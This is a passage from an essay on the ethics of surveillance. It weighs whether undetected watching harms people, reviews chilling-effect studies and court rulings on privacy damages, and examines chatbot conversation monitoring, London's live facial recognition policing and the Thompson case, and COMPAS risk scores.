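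American officials relied heavily on the distinction between holding data and reading it. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes a Defense Department definition under which electronic data counts as "collected" only once it "has been processed into intelligible form". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, compared the NSA's store to a library in which very few of the books are ever read. Schneier replies that, by this standard, a friend with thousands of unread books at home would have no book collection. His example refutes the official use of "collect", but not the only claim Posner and Macnish need, which is that owners learn nothing from books they haven't read.

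The legal scholar William Simon takes the sceptical case further in *Boston Review*. He argues that privacy advocates, many of them on the left, are paranoid about the state, though they rely on it for welfare and regulation. He also calls them nostalgic because they judge what is private by what people are used to, an appeal to custom that would embarrass them in an argument about gay marriage. Finally, he faults them for individualism, because they want each person to control what others know about her. His counterexample is *Pride and Prejudice*, in which Darcy grows up and finds love only after he leaves the estate where people see him as he chooses to be seen.

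Simon also thinks that broad electronic surveillance is often fairer than targeted surveillance. A camera that records only cars running a red light captures less than a police officer at the junction would see, and it makes fewer mistakes. Surveillance of everyone spreads its burdens widely, so people are more likely to protest if officials abuse it. His belief that algorithms are free of the unconscious bias that affects police officers now looks implausible, but we can accept it here because the test assumes perfect fairness.

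His best argument concerns reciprocity. When aeroplanes first flew over people's land, courts could have treated each flight as a trespass. They mostly didn't, because everybody gains from air travel and the small burdens even out. Simon suggests that personal data is often similar, since patients benefit from research on other patients' records, and someone who withholds her own is a free rider. He accepts that spying on people's solitude or intimacy needs a strong justification, but says that critics of government surveillance have trouble finding cases of serious harm and appeal instead to its "chilling effect".

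### What the watched person loses

The sceptic's perfect case involves no privacy harm as Ryan Calo defines it in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011). Calo recognises two kinds. A *subjective* privacy harm is the perception of unwanted observation, with the anxiety or embarrassment it brings. An *objective* privacy harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. Calo compares them to the legal concepts of assault, the apprehension of a blow, and battery, the blow itself. The undetected birdwatcher causes neither kind of harm, since the couple perceive nothing and he makes no use of what he sees. Calo accepts this and says that a privacy violation can occur without a privacy harm.

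Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove take a broader view of harm in *Privacy Harms* (2022), a typology meant to help American courts. They list physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms include a person's loss of control over her data, a company's failure to inform her, and the thwarting of her expectations, all of which can happen without her ever finding out. But a sceptic will deny that losing control is a harm when nothing follows from it, and listing it as one doesn't answer him. Citron and Solove avoid this objection with a second argument, that courts shouldn't insist on proof of harm where a lawsuit serves mainly to deter careless or deceitful companies.

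Andrew Roberts, whose work builds on Pettit's account of domination, does offer an explanation. In *A republican account of the value of privacy* (2015), he says that a theory of privacy should cover three cases: a person loses privacy and suffers interference as a result, she knows of the loss but suffers no interference, or she neither knows of the loss nor suffers interference. Liberal theories easily account for the first case but have trouble with the third.

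His thesis, *Privacy in the Republic* (2019), works through an example. Someone reads your internet browsing history, finds something shameful, and tells a friend, and a third person overhears. If they use what they know to close off your choices, any liberal can explain what is wrong. If they don't use it, but you find out that they know, a liberal can still appeal to autonomy. Roberts cites the philosopher Beate Roessler, who argues that people who know that others know their secrets start to see themselves from outside and stop acting naturally. If they don't use it and you never find out, neither explanation applies. Roberts argues that all three people have still acquired a power over you that you don't control. They could expose you, threaten you or steer you, and you remain safe only as long as they stay benevolent.

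Roberts describes a real case, in which large British construction companies kept a secret database of 3,200 workers they considered troublemakers. Anyone with access could end a worker's chances of getting a job, and the worker had no idea the file existed. Schneier reports in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* that Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist, has used Pettit's idea of domination in the same way. She was rebutting people who say that gathering the "haystack" of data is harmless and that the law should regulate only its use.

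A case from Posner's *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008) shows the limits of this account. Posner separates a pure interest in concealment from an instrumental one, the fear that others will use the information against you. In his case, a stranger in a remote country sees nude photographs that someone secretly took of a woman, and the photographs are then destroyed. Posner says that if she learns of this she may be distressed, and that her distress is a real harm even if irrational. But if she never learns of it, and the stranger doesn't know who she is and soon dies, he has no power over her, so Roberts can't explain what is wrong. Benn can explain it, at least if the photographer deceived her about being alone.

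The opposite case is an agency that stores your messages for ten years and never opens them. Benn's objection is weaker here because nobody has watched you, though the agency may still have deceived you about the conditions in which you wrote. Roberts's objection applies in full, because the agency can open the messages whenever it likes. The agency also meets Pettit's requirement that a dominator know of his power, since it knows it has this access even though it has read nothing.

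People can therefore object both to being watched while they falsely believe they are alone and to the power that whoever holds the record has over them. A more accurate system would resolve neither complaint, though a filter that kept any human from reading innocent people's records would greatly reduce the first.

The complaint about power has a different remedy, which is for laws and courts to restrict how the information is used. If they do so reliably, under the kind of democratic control that Pettit requires, the agency dominates no one. Friedman and Citron (2024) set out requirements for bulk collection by the police, including transparency, clear proof that it serves a legitimate purpose, measures to minimise harm, and judicial review. Beyond legal limits, Roberts wants citizens to help write the rules on privacy, so that an intrusion under those rules carries out their collective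 will. He objects only to watching that the people watched can't control, which includes every programme that officials keep secret from the public.

The philosopher David Archard thinks this anxiety is overdone. He allows people a right not to be seen in intimate moments, but not a right to stop others from knowing things about them. He writes that someone who can't act because others know her secrets has "a weak personality". Roberts replies with evidence that the anxiety is normal. People whom a British government committee surveyed in the early 1970s ranked privacy first among seven social and civil rights issues, ahead of free speech. Psychologists have also found that negative moods make people attend more to the expectations of others. This evidence may justify the anxiety, but it doesn't apply to someone who doesn't know that anyone knows her secrets. Roberts could give a better reply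 from his own theory, which is that employers had power over the men on the construction blacklist however strong the men's personalities were.

Another argument, about the public as a whole, starts from the observation that who is present in a conversation affects what kind of conversation it can be. Members of an activist group may have nothing to hide from the government and still need to talk without it there. Feminist consciousness-raising groups excluded men for a similar reason. A government that listens to everyone takes away people's power to decide together who takes part in their discussions. This matters under Jürgen Habermas's theory of the public sphere, which holds that a democracy's decisions are legitimate only if they grow out of public discussion that citizens conduct by their own rules. On this view, a government that collects citizens' messages has inserted itself into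 that discussion, whether or not anyone misuses the messages.

This argument covers something that the theories about individuals miss. No single person has a right to decide who belongs to the groups she moves in, so no one person's claim amounts to the whole complaint. The argument is most convincing when people know about the surveillance, because if nobody suspects the microphone, the activists talk as they would without it. To say that they have still lost control over who is present is to repeat Benn's objection on behalf of a group. Consent also raises a puzzle, since a public that openly voted for such a programme would be exercising the collective control that the programme is supposed to take away. A defender could answer that minorities need forums of their own, which a majority should not open to the state.

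### Do people censor themselves?

Researchers have tried to measure the chilling effect that Simon doubts. The disclosures of June 2013 created a natural experiment, because millions of people learned at about the same time that agencies might be recording what they read.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) looked at traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He took the topics from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The data ran from January 2012 to August 2014, and Penney fitted one trend to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. Traffic had been rising, but in June 2013 it dropped by between a fifth and a third, depending on the comparison, and then kept falling. The comparison groups of articles showed no such break.

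The design can't show who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so some of the fall may be that interest fading. The comparison groups help account for changes across Wikipedia, but not for changes specific to interest in terrorism.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's index of search volume for 282 terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the American government or embarrass her in front of friends. After June 2013, searches for terms with a high government rating fell relative to the others. In the United States the decline mainly affected these terms, while in other countries people also searched less for personally sensitive things, such as health problems.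 The declines were only a few percent. This study covers far more terms than Penney's and has a better comparison, since users went on searching for harmless things as before. But the index shows relative popularity rather than numbers of searches, and the same doubt about news applies.

Experiments can separate the effect of believing one is watched from the effect of the news. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, share it or like it. Some had first read a reminder that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder reduced willingness to respond mainly among those who thought their views were unpopular and also regarded surveillance as justified. In a later survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, Penney found that 62% said they would be less likely to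 write about certain topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. Both studies recorded what people said they would do, and people often act less cautiously or less bravely than they say they will.

A laboratory study by Kiley Seymour and colleagues (2024) avoided this weakness. Its 54 participants did a visual task in which faces gradually became visible, and some knew that cameras were filming them. Those participants became aware of the faces almost a second sooner than the others. They had no reason to fake this difference and apparently didn't notice it. But the sample is small, and seeing a face sooner is very different from keeping quiet about politics.

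Together, the studies make it likely that some people avoid some subjects when they think the state is watching, though the effect on actual behaviour may be modest. But they can't show that the couple in the bushes was harmed, because they all measure what happens when people *believe* that someone is watching. The NSA's programmes were already running in secret during the months that Penney, Marthews and Tucker used as their baseline, and people were reading and searching freely. A false rumour of surveillance could have deterred them just as much as the truth did. If the whole objection to surveillance were self-censorship, the agencies could have met it by keeping their secret better.

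### Damages without misuse

Courts have to decide whether a person can claim anything when someone has mishandled information about her but nothing further has happened. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court mostly said no. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had flagged people as possibly being on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because they shared a name with someone on it. A class of 8,185 people sued. The company had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the court let those people claim damages. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files, and the court held, by five votes to four, that these people had suffered no concrete harm from them and couldn't sue for damages in federal court. The majority compared such an alert to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

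The alerts were errors, so perfect accuracy would have prevented the case. But the reasoning also applies to accurate files, because if a false and damaging file causes no concrete harm while it remains undisclosed, a true one hardly could.

de Bruin (2010), in *The Liberal Value of Privacy*, had already criticised American courts for reasoning in this way about data breaches, under the slogan "no harm, no foul". He argues that an invasion of privacy that makes interference possible, as many cases of identity theft do, is itself an actual harm to a person's liberty. Unusually, he relies only on negative freedom. His argument resembles Carter and Kramer's reply about the kind master, with the difference that the thief's new opportunities come from information.

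On 18 November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice took nearly the opposite view from the American court. Unknown people had used Facebook's contact search to match phone numbers to profiles, and in 2021 data on about 533 million users appeared online. One user sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to compensation for non-material damage. The court held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be such damage. The user didn't have to show that anyone had misused the data, or that he had suffered fear or any other noticeable consequence. The judges suggested that compensation of about €100 might be appropriate.

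A European ruling from earlier in 2024 sets a limit to this. A shop assistant at an electronics store had mistakenly given another man a customer's purchase and paperwork, which included the customer's address, employer and income. Staff got everything back within about half an hour, and nobody had read the papers. The EU's Court of Justice held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse isn't damage when it is clear that the other person never learned the documents' contents. The case closely resembles Macnish's diary example, and the ruling supports his view. European judges will therefore compensate people for losing control of data that has leaked, but not for fears that prove groundless.

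American law also offers some protection against undetected watching. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a landlord had hidden a listening device in a married couple's bedroom, and New Hampshire's highest court let them sue without claiming that anyone had listened. The couple had found the device, however, so they could prove it was there. In February 2013, four months before Snowden's disclosures, the US Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who believed that the government was intercepting their calls, because they couldn't prove that it was. Remedies that depend on a victim's complaint will therefore seldom apply to an observer who stays hidden.

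The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) by examining the system instead of the individual's injury. It treated bulk interception as interfering more with privacy at each stage, from capture through automated searching to reading by an analyst, and required safeguards throughout. On this view, capture counts, but only a little. A separate opinion attached to the judgment gives a reason to take capture more seriously. It says that privacy secures "a realm for unobserved activity", and democracies depend on this because people who can't govern themselves can't share in governing a country.

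### Machines that can read

The computers Posner described in 2005 searched for names, addresses and phone numbers. Somebody had to read a message to find out whether it was angry, adulterous or disloyal, and the cost of salaries limited how many messages an agency could read. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) draws on research that identifies the high cost of human labour as a historical check on state surveillance. Language models remove much of that cost because they can summarise a conversation or judge its tone in seconds. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that machines only sort messages and leave the reading to people.

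Samir Chopra and White replied to arguments like Posner's in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* (2007), well before such models existed. They hold that what matters is what the reader of a person's email is able and empowered to do, and that it is irrelevant whether the only reader is artificial. A spam filter that forgets each message after sorting it can do very little to anyone, but a program that can describe the message to an official or lock the sender's account can do a good deal, even though it feels nothing. One can also make this point on Macnish's own terms, since it seems contrived to insist that a ministry never had access to letters when it acts on what its software finds in them.

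The companies that run chatbots have such programs. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a ChatGPT user who is planning to hurt someone else, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account and, if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, tell the police. OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 allowed it to keep a conversation that its classifiers had flagged for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Anthropic had also built a tool called Clio, which uses its model Claude to summarise conversations, remove identifying details and group similar summaries together. Staff who use Clio to study how people use Claude see the groups, not the individual chats. By Chopra and White's standard, Clio used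 in this way is much less of a threat than a system that can name the user.

In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI disclosed that it had flagged and banned the attacker's account the previous June. Its staff had considered going to the police but decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan. Canadian ministers summoned the company to explain itself. The public was angry that OpenAI had read the chats without reporting them, and few people complained about the reading itself.

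A perfectly accurate detector would have settled that argument, and it would end the false alarms that send police to novelists' homes. Staff would never see an innocent user's conversation. But the company would still hold the conversations and decide which kinds of talk to look for, how long to keep the results and whom to tell. Unlike the couple in the bushes, its users can read a published policy, and unlike the people whose calls the NSA logged, they can switch to another company or confide in none. These differences weaken both complaints, but less so for someone who has already told a chatbot about her marriage, her illness and her debts. She can close her account but can't make the company delete what its policy allows it to keep.

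## Live facial recognition in London

Unlike the couple in the bushes, who had no idea that anyone could see them, people in London usually get some warning when the Metropolitan Police (the Met), the city's main force, scans their faces. Officers normally announce the location beforehand and put up signs near a marked van. Their software also deletes the facial data of everyone it doesn't match to a wanted person. These safeguards make the Met's cameras harder to object to than a secret agency that stores everyone's messages for ten years.

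### From a face to a stop

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police began using it in 2016, and it became a routine tool in January 2020. Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), describe the procedure in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

The Met's policy allows a deployment for three purposes: to police a "hotspot" for crime or missing people, to protect a public event or important infrastructure, or to find someone based on specific intelligence placing them at the location. Officers first draw up a watchlist. For a crime hotspot, it can include people they suspect of serious crimes or of offences common in that area, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. Software turns each person's photograph into a *template*,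 a set of numbers describing their facial features.

During a deployment, cameras film everyone who crosses a stretch of pavement. The software makes a template of each face, compares it with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes the threshold, 0.64 since July 2024, the system produces an alert. A trained officer then compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. Under the policy, officers are expected to approach in most cases, but they should not treat an alert alone as grounds for an arrest or a search.

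If there is no alert, the system deletes the template immediately and blurs the person's face on the officers' screens. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the footage within 31 days.

In 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the Met scanned about 1.7 million faces, an average of about 13,000 per deployment. The average watchlist had 15,537 names, and police typically found about nine of those people per deployment.

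### How often it is wrong

The counts below come from the police and the government. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the number of arrests, and BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the numbers of faces scanned and false alerts. For the calendar year 2025, South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives the numbers of faces scanned and arrests, and the number of false alerts comes from a statement by the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The Croydon figures cover a trial of fixed cameras in south London from October 2025 to March 2026.

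| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Calendar year 2025 | over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
| Croydon fixed cameras | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |

In the year to September 2025, the system wrongly flagged about one face in 300,000. The rate was higher from January to early September 2024, at one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts in that period were false. In the rest of 2024, the system produced 453 alerts, none of them false.

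The National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute, tested the software in 2023 on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged one face in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 names and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. At one in 6,000, three million faces would have produced 500 false alerts, but the Met had ten while using longer watchlists. The Met's higher threshold probably explains much of the difference.

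A higher threshold also lets more wanted people pass undetected. The table does not include these false negatives, because nobody knows how many people on a watchlist passed the cameras without an alert.

The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or gender in how often the system wrongly flagged people or recognised those on the list. On the street, however, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

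Whether the imbalance could be due to chance depends on who walked past the cameras. If false alerts fell at random on the people scanned, the probability that at least eight in ten would be for black people is about 5% in a crowd that was half black, and about 1% in a crowd that was 40% black. Only about 13% of Londoners are black, though the share is higher in some of the places where the Met deploys. The imbalance is therefore harder to dismiss as chance than the small number of alerts suggests.

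Facial recognition software tends to confuse people with others who look like them, so a watchlist with a disproportionate number of black men would produce more false alerts about black men, even if the software handled every face equally well. A higher number of such alerts therefore doesn't prove that the software is worse at telling black faces apart, and equal performance in a laboratory doesn't guarantee that false alerts will be spread equally on the street.

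### With the errors gone

Suppose the Met fixed all of this, so that every alert identified someone on the watchlist, the system missed nobody on it, and no group was scanned more than its share. What could a woman who walks past the van and isn't on the list still object to?

The sceptic can cite *Bridges*, a 2020 case against South Wales Police in which the Court of Appeal considered almost exactly her argument. The judges held that scanning had a negligible effect on someone who wasn't on the watchlist and whom the police didn't stop, and that this effect didn't carry more weight because other people were in the same position. On this view, three million negligible burdens don't add up to a serious one, and the public benefits from hundreds of arrests.

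The courts accept that police interfere with someone's right to a private life when they measure her face to check who she is, even if the computer deletes the result at once, but not when they merely photograph her in a public street. The check is a little like an officer asking every shopper for identification, except that it takes none of the shopper's time. If that were the only effect, most people would probably accept it as they accept a bag search at a museum.

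The check also affects what some people do. Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the High Court that she had decided not to attend a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced that it would use facial recognition there. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival. A more accurate system wouldn't bring her back, because she isn't mainly afraid of being misidentified. Assuming the system really deletes her data, she has reason to stay away only if she doubts that the police will keep to the present rules about whom they list and what they delete.

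That suggests the main thing left is power. Once the cameras are in place, the police only have to add someone to the list to learn when she passes a camera. They don't need her cooperation or any new equipment. The woman by the van is anonymous only because she isn't on the list, and she doesn't decide who is. This is the sort of power a kind master has, and it extends over everyone who uses the street.

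She may not be able to avoid being scanned, either. Carlo said she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces near the cameras, and that one officer had agreed that covering your face was legal but called it "suspicious activity". Holgate and Farbey refused to admit this statement as evidence, because it concerned how officers behaved and the case was about the wording of the policy. If Carlo is right, people who try to avoid being scanned risk being stopped.

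Perfect matching also doesn't settle whether the police should stop the people it identifies. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at that year's Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or registration rules. If all the matches were correct, the software made no error in the other 79 cases. Its accuracy doesn't show that those stops were justified, though many people will think they were. The Met's lists can also include every missing person it is looking for, and an adult who left home on purpose may be very unhappy to be correctly identified.

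### A stronger instrument

The legal scholar Julia Powles and the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum have argued that improving such systems can make things worse. When they wrote *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), facial recognition worked especially badly on women of colour, partly because developers had trained it on too few pictures of them. More pictures would close the gap, but Powles and Nissenbaum thought that the people who supplied those pictures would be helping to perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification". The groups the software had misread would become as easy to track as everybody else, and the debate about bias would have crowded out the question of whether to build the system at all.

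In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, called for a ban on facial recognition. They argued that obscurity keeps people in a crowd fairly safe from strangers, because identifying someone takes work, and that facial recognition does this work in an instant. Unlike a phone, a face can't be left at home. Governments already hold named photographs, and cities already have cameras that could supply images to the software. Hartzog and Selinger expected each accepted use to make the next one easier. They listed perfect enforcement of the law among the harms, and a more accurate system brings that closer.

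Both arguments predict that police will use a better system more, and London fits that prediction well. When the Met published its ten false alerts, it also announced that it would deploy the system more often each week. The Home Office is paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales, and it assures the public that independent testers have checked the vans' algorithm. Permanent cameras have followed in Croydon. None of this proves that accuracy caused the expansion, but a force that wrongly stopped hundreds of people a year would have found such an expansion much harder to defend.

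An accurate system may still be useless. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that a trial by the railway police in London cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

The sceptic can accept the prediction but reject the conclusion. Errors do restrain surveillance somewhat, but the burden falls on the people whom the police wrongly stop, and nobody should want to protect the public's obscurity that way. Powles and Nissenbaum could agree, since they want people to ask whether to build the system, not to keep it inaccurate. A perfect matcher would also compare well with older methods. Most stop and searches in England and Wales lead to no further action, whereas the matcher would direct officers only to people on the list.

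The police have a strong case on public safety too. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation suspects. By April 2026, total arrests had passed 2,100. In Croydon, the Met reported that crime fell 10.5% from the year before and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21%. Rowley argues that policing will fail if criminals adopt new technology and the police can't.

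The arrests are better evidence than the fall in crime. The Home Office gives no figures for similar areas without cameras, so Croydon might have become safer anyway. The police would also have caught some of these people by other means. But even if only a few hundred of them would have stayed free, stopping just one rapist from attacking again matters enormously. Each passer-by is subjected to only a fraction of a second of computer processing, so anyone who objects only to the scan itself is likely to lose this argument.

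An objection to the power the police have over scanning is harder to outweigh, because they could make most of these arrests without unrestricted discretion. If the law settled who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, and somebody enforced it, Londoners might get the arrests without depending on the goodwill of the police. English courts have twice considered whether the rules achieve that.

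### Bridges and Thompson

Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him while he was out shopping and again at a protest. The Court of Appeal found in his favour in 2020, although it considered the effect on him negligible. It held that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion. The policies had no criteria for where officers could use the cameras, and they allowed officers to add "other persons where intelligence is required" to watchlists, which could mean almost anyone. The court also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Better software would have answered this second criticism, but officers would still have had too much discretion.

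The case against the Met began with a misidentification. On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker who tries to keep young people out of gangs, to his brother. The courts wanted the brother for breaching bail after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted the match, but they questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* says that they held him for almost 30 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents.

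Thompson and Carlo sued together. The Met published a new policy that September, then settled the part of the claim that arose from the old policy and paid Thompson. So when the case reached court in January 2026, it was about the new policy rather than his stop. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras.

Thompson and Carlo relied on three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect private life (Article 8), freedom of expression (Article 10) and freedom of assembly (Article 11). A state may restrict these rights only under rules that have the "quality of law". The public must be able to find the rules and foresee roughly how they will apply, and the rules must prevent arbitrary decisions. Both sides agreed that the test was the same for all three articles, so the judges gave a single answer. Thompson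 and Carlo accepted that the police may sometimes use facial recognition, and they didn't argue that the Met's use was disproportionate.

The test comes from an earlier case in which Lord Sumption said that a discretion must not be so broad that it depends in practice on "the will of those who apply it". This is very close to what republicans mean by arbitrary power. But Holgate and Farbey asked only whether published rules constrain the officers. A republican like Pettit would also ask whether the people being scanned have any control over the rules. The Met's commissioner had written this policy himself, after withdrawing an earlier one.

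Much of the argument was about how much of London the policy covered. The policy defines a crime hotspot as a small area where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command. Officers can use the cameras in hotspots and on routes into them. Martin Utley, a mathematician hired by the claimants, estimated that this allowed them to use the cameras in 85% of London, or 62% if he counted only roads and paths. The Met replied that hotspots cover 25% of the city, and only 7.6% once rivers, buildings and other unusable places are excluded. The judges thought that neither of Utley's figures mattered, because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful or arbitrary.

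The claimants also objected that the Met could identify hotspots partly by "operational experience", which they considered too vague. The judges read this as the force's collective knowledge of crime in London, and contrasted it with the hunches of individual officers that had led European judges to condemn British stop and search powers in 2010. Thompson and Carlo then pointed out that some watchlists were exactly the same length, and suggested that the Met was using the same list in different places. The judges accepted that this may have happened but said that it concerned how the Met applied its policy, which they had not been asked to rule on.

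Finally, nothing stopped the Met from looking in north-east London for a man who lived and offended in the south-west. Holgate and Farbey answered that the policy links many of the people on a hotspot's list to the kinds of crime common in that area, though people wanted by the courts or suspected of serious crime need no link to the place. But a senior officer must find each deployment proportionate and consider whether it could deter people from protesting or worshipping. The judges held that these rules together were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and they dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

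The judges said that if a watchlist can properly contain some names, adding others makes no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by. This step in their reasoning looks weak, because in the laboratory's tests of real software, a list ten times as long produced about ten times as many false alerts. With perfect software, the judges would be right that extra names cause no extra errors, but each new category of names would still widen what the police can do with the same camera.

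William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, criticises the case on the legal blog Inforrm, mainly for the questions it left undecided. The court didn't decide whether the Met's use of facial recognition is necessary, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. The claimants "no more than faintly asserted", in the judges' words, that the Met might concentrate its cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live, and Page calls this a missed opportunity. He also notes that the judges declined to consider permanent cameras, although the Met had already installed some in Croydon. All of these questions except the one about ethnic minorities, which concerns fairness, would matter just as much if the software never made a mistake. Thompson intends to appeal, and Carlo's organisation, Big Brother Watch, is raising money for the appeal through *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

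### Rules from Parliament

On 4 November 2026 the government said it would replace the current mix of laws and local policies with a new legal framework. An independent watchdog would oversee how the police use facial recognition and similar technologies. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it from using the technology. The police would have to use technology that independent testers had checked for bias by age, gender and race. The police would also have a binding code of practice, and businesses such as shops would have a separate code.

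The law would also require the use of facial recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led", which the Home Office says means that officers believe wanted people could be present in an area. This limit is weak because, with more than 15,000 names on a watchlist, officers could honestly believe that about almost any busy street. Bridges's lawyers had argued for a stricter test, at least a reasonable suspicion that the people on the list may be there, but the courts didn't think the law required it.

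The permitted uses may also be broad. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) describes them as law enforcement and limited safeguarding. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the framework to other public bodies and lists helping the police adopt emerging surveillance technologies among its aims. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports on government plans to use live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement. This use would require a different watchlist but no improvement in the software.

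William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of both technologies and supports the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he describes live facial recognition as intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights, but thinks good legislation can reduce the risks. He also says the government has not explained how it will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, or whether the watchdog will have enough money.

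*Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, by the campaign group Statewatch, argues that the technology's effects reach so far that no legal framework could be adequate. That claim is too strong if the complaint is about arbitrary power. Police can search homes and lock people up, which are much greater powers, and few people think the law cannot control those. If Parliament decided who could go on a watchlist, and an independent body could inspect the lists and stop a force that broke the rules, the woman by the van would no longer depend on the goodwill of the police. She might still dislike the cameras, but she would be in much the same position as someone who loses a vote about a new road.

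Hartzog and Selinger have a better reason for doubt, which is that rules are easier to change than cameras are to remove. Once a city has a permanent network, extending it to a new group of people takes only an amendment and a new list. A law that required a vote in Parliament for each new purpose would make this harder, though not impossible. It therefore matters whether the law or the cameras come first, and in London the cameras are coming first. In mid-November Webster was still waiting for the government to put its bill before Parliament. According to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), the Met planned to start scanning shoppers with permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December.

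## Risk scores in American criminal courts

A perfect risk score would pick out people who are going to commit a crime, whereas a perfect version of the Met's software would pick out people the police already want. An American judge could use the score to keep people in jail for something they hadn't done, which is a far heavier burden than a fraction of a second of computer processing.

The best known of these tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the company Northpointe designed it to help corrections officials place, supervise and treat offenders. The software combines a person's criminal record with interview answers to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. American judges have since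 used the scores to set bail, decide whom to release before trial and sentence defendants.

### If ProPublica had found no disparity

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe replied that its scores were calibrated for both races. Both claims could be true, as in the example of the lender and its two groups of borrowers.

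Narayanan leaves open whether using COMPAS would have been just without this gap, but he lists complaints that would still apply. The state would still be jailing people to prevent future crimes, and defendants would still struggle to understand or challenge their scores. Neighbourhoods that had already lost many residents to prison would still suffer from losing more.

Narayanan thinks these complaints get too little attention because a focus on disparities suits many people. It gives computer scientists a clean mathematical problem, lawyers an established body of law to apply, and journalists a story that readers grasp at once. Companies can accept it too, since they can adjust a model and advertise the result. He admits that he is generalizing, but his main point doesn't depend on why the debate became so narrow.

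Fixing disparities has sometimes helped. British police changed a tool after people complained that it flagged too many residents of poor neighbourhoods. Where fixing the disparity has not ended the harm, Narayanan finds three root causes. In some cases the disparity is only a symptom of an institution that works badly. In others, people have no way to get an explanation or appeal, often because the software was meant to save the cost of human review. The remaining cases involve a political question. When Amazon chose where to offer free same-day delivery in 2016, it said it considered only cost and efficiency, yet white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a qualifying area. Narayanan argues that the public should decide how far Amazon should go to make up for centuries of injustice, and that no definition of fairness can settle the question.

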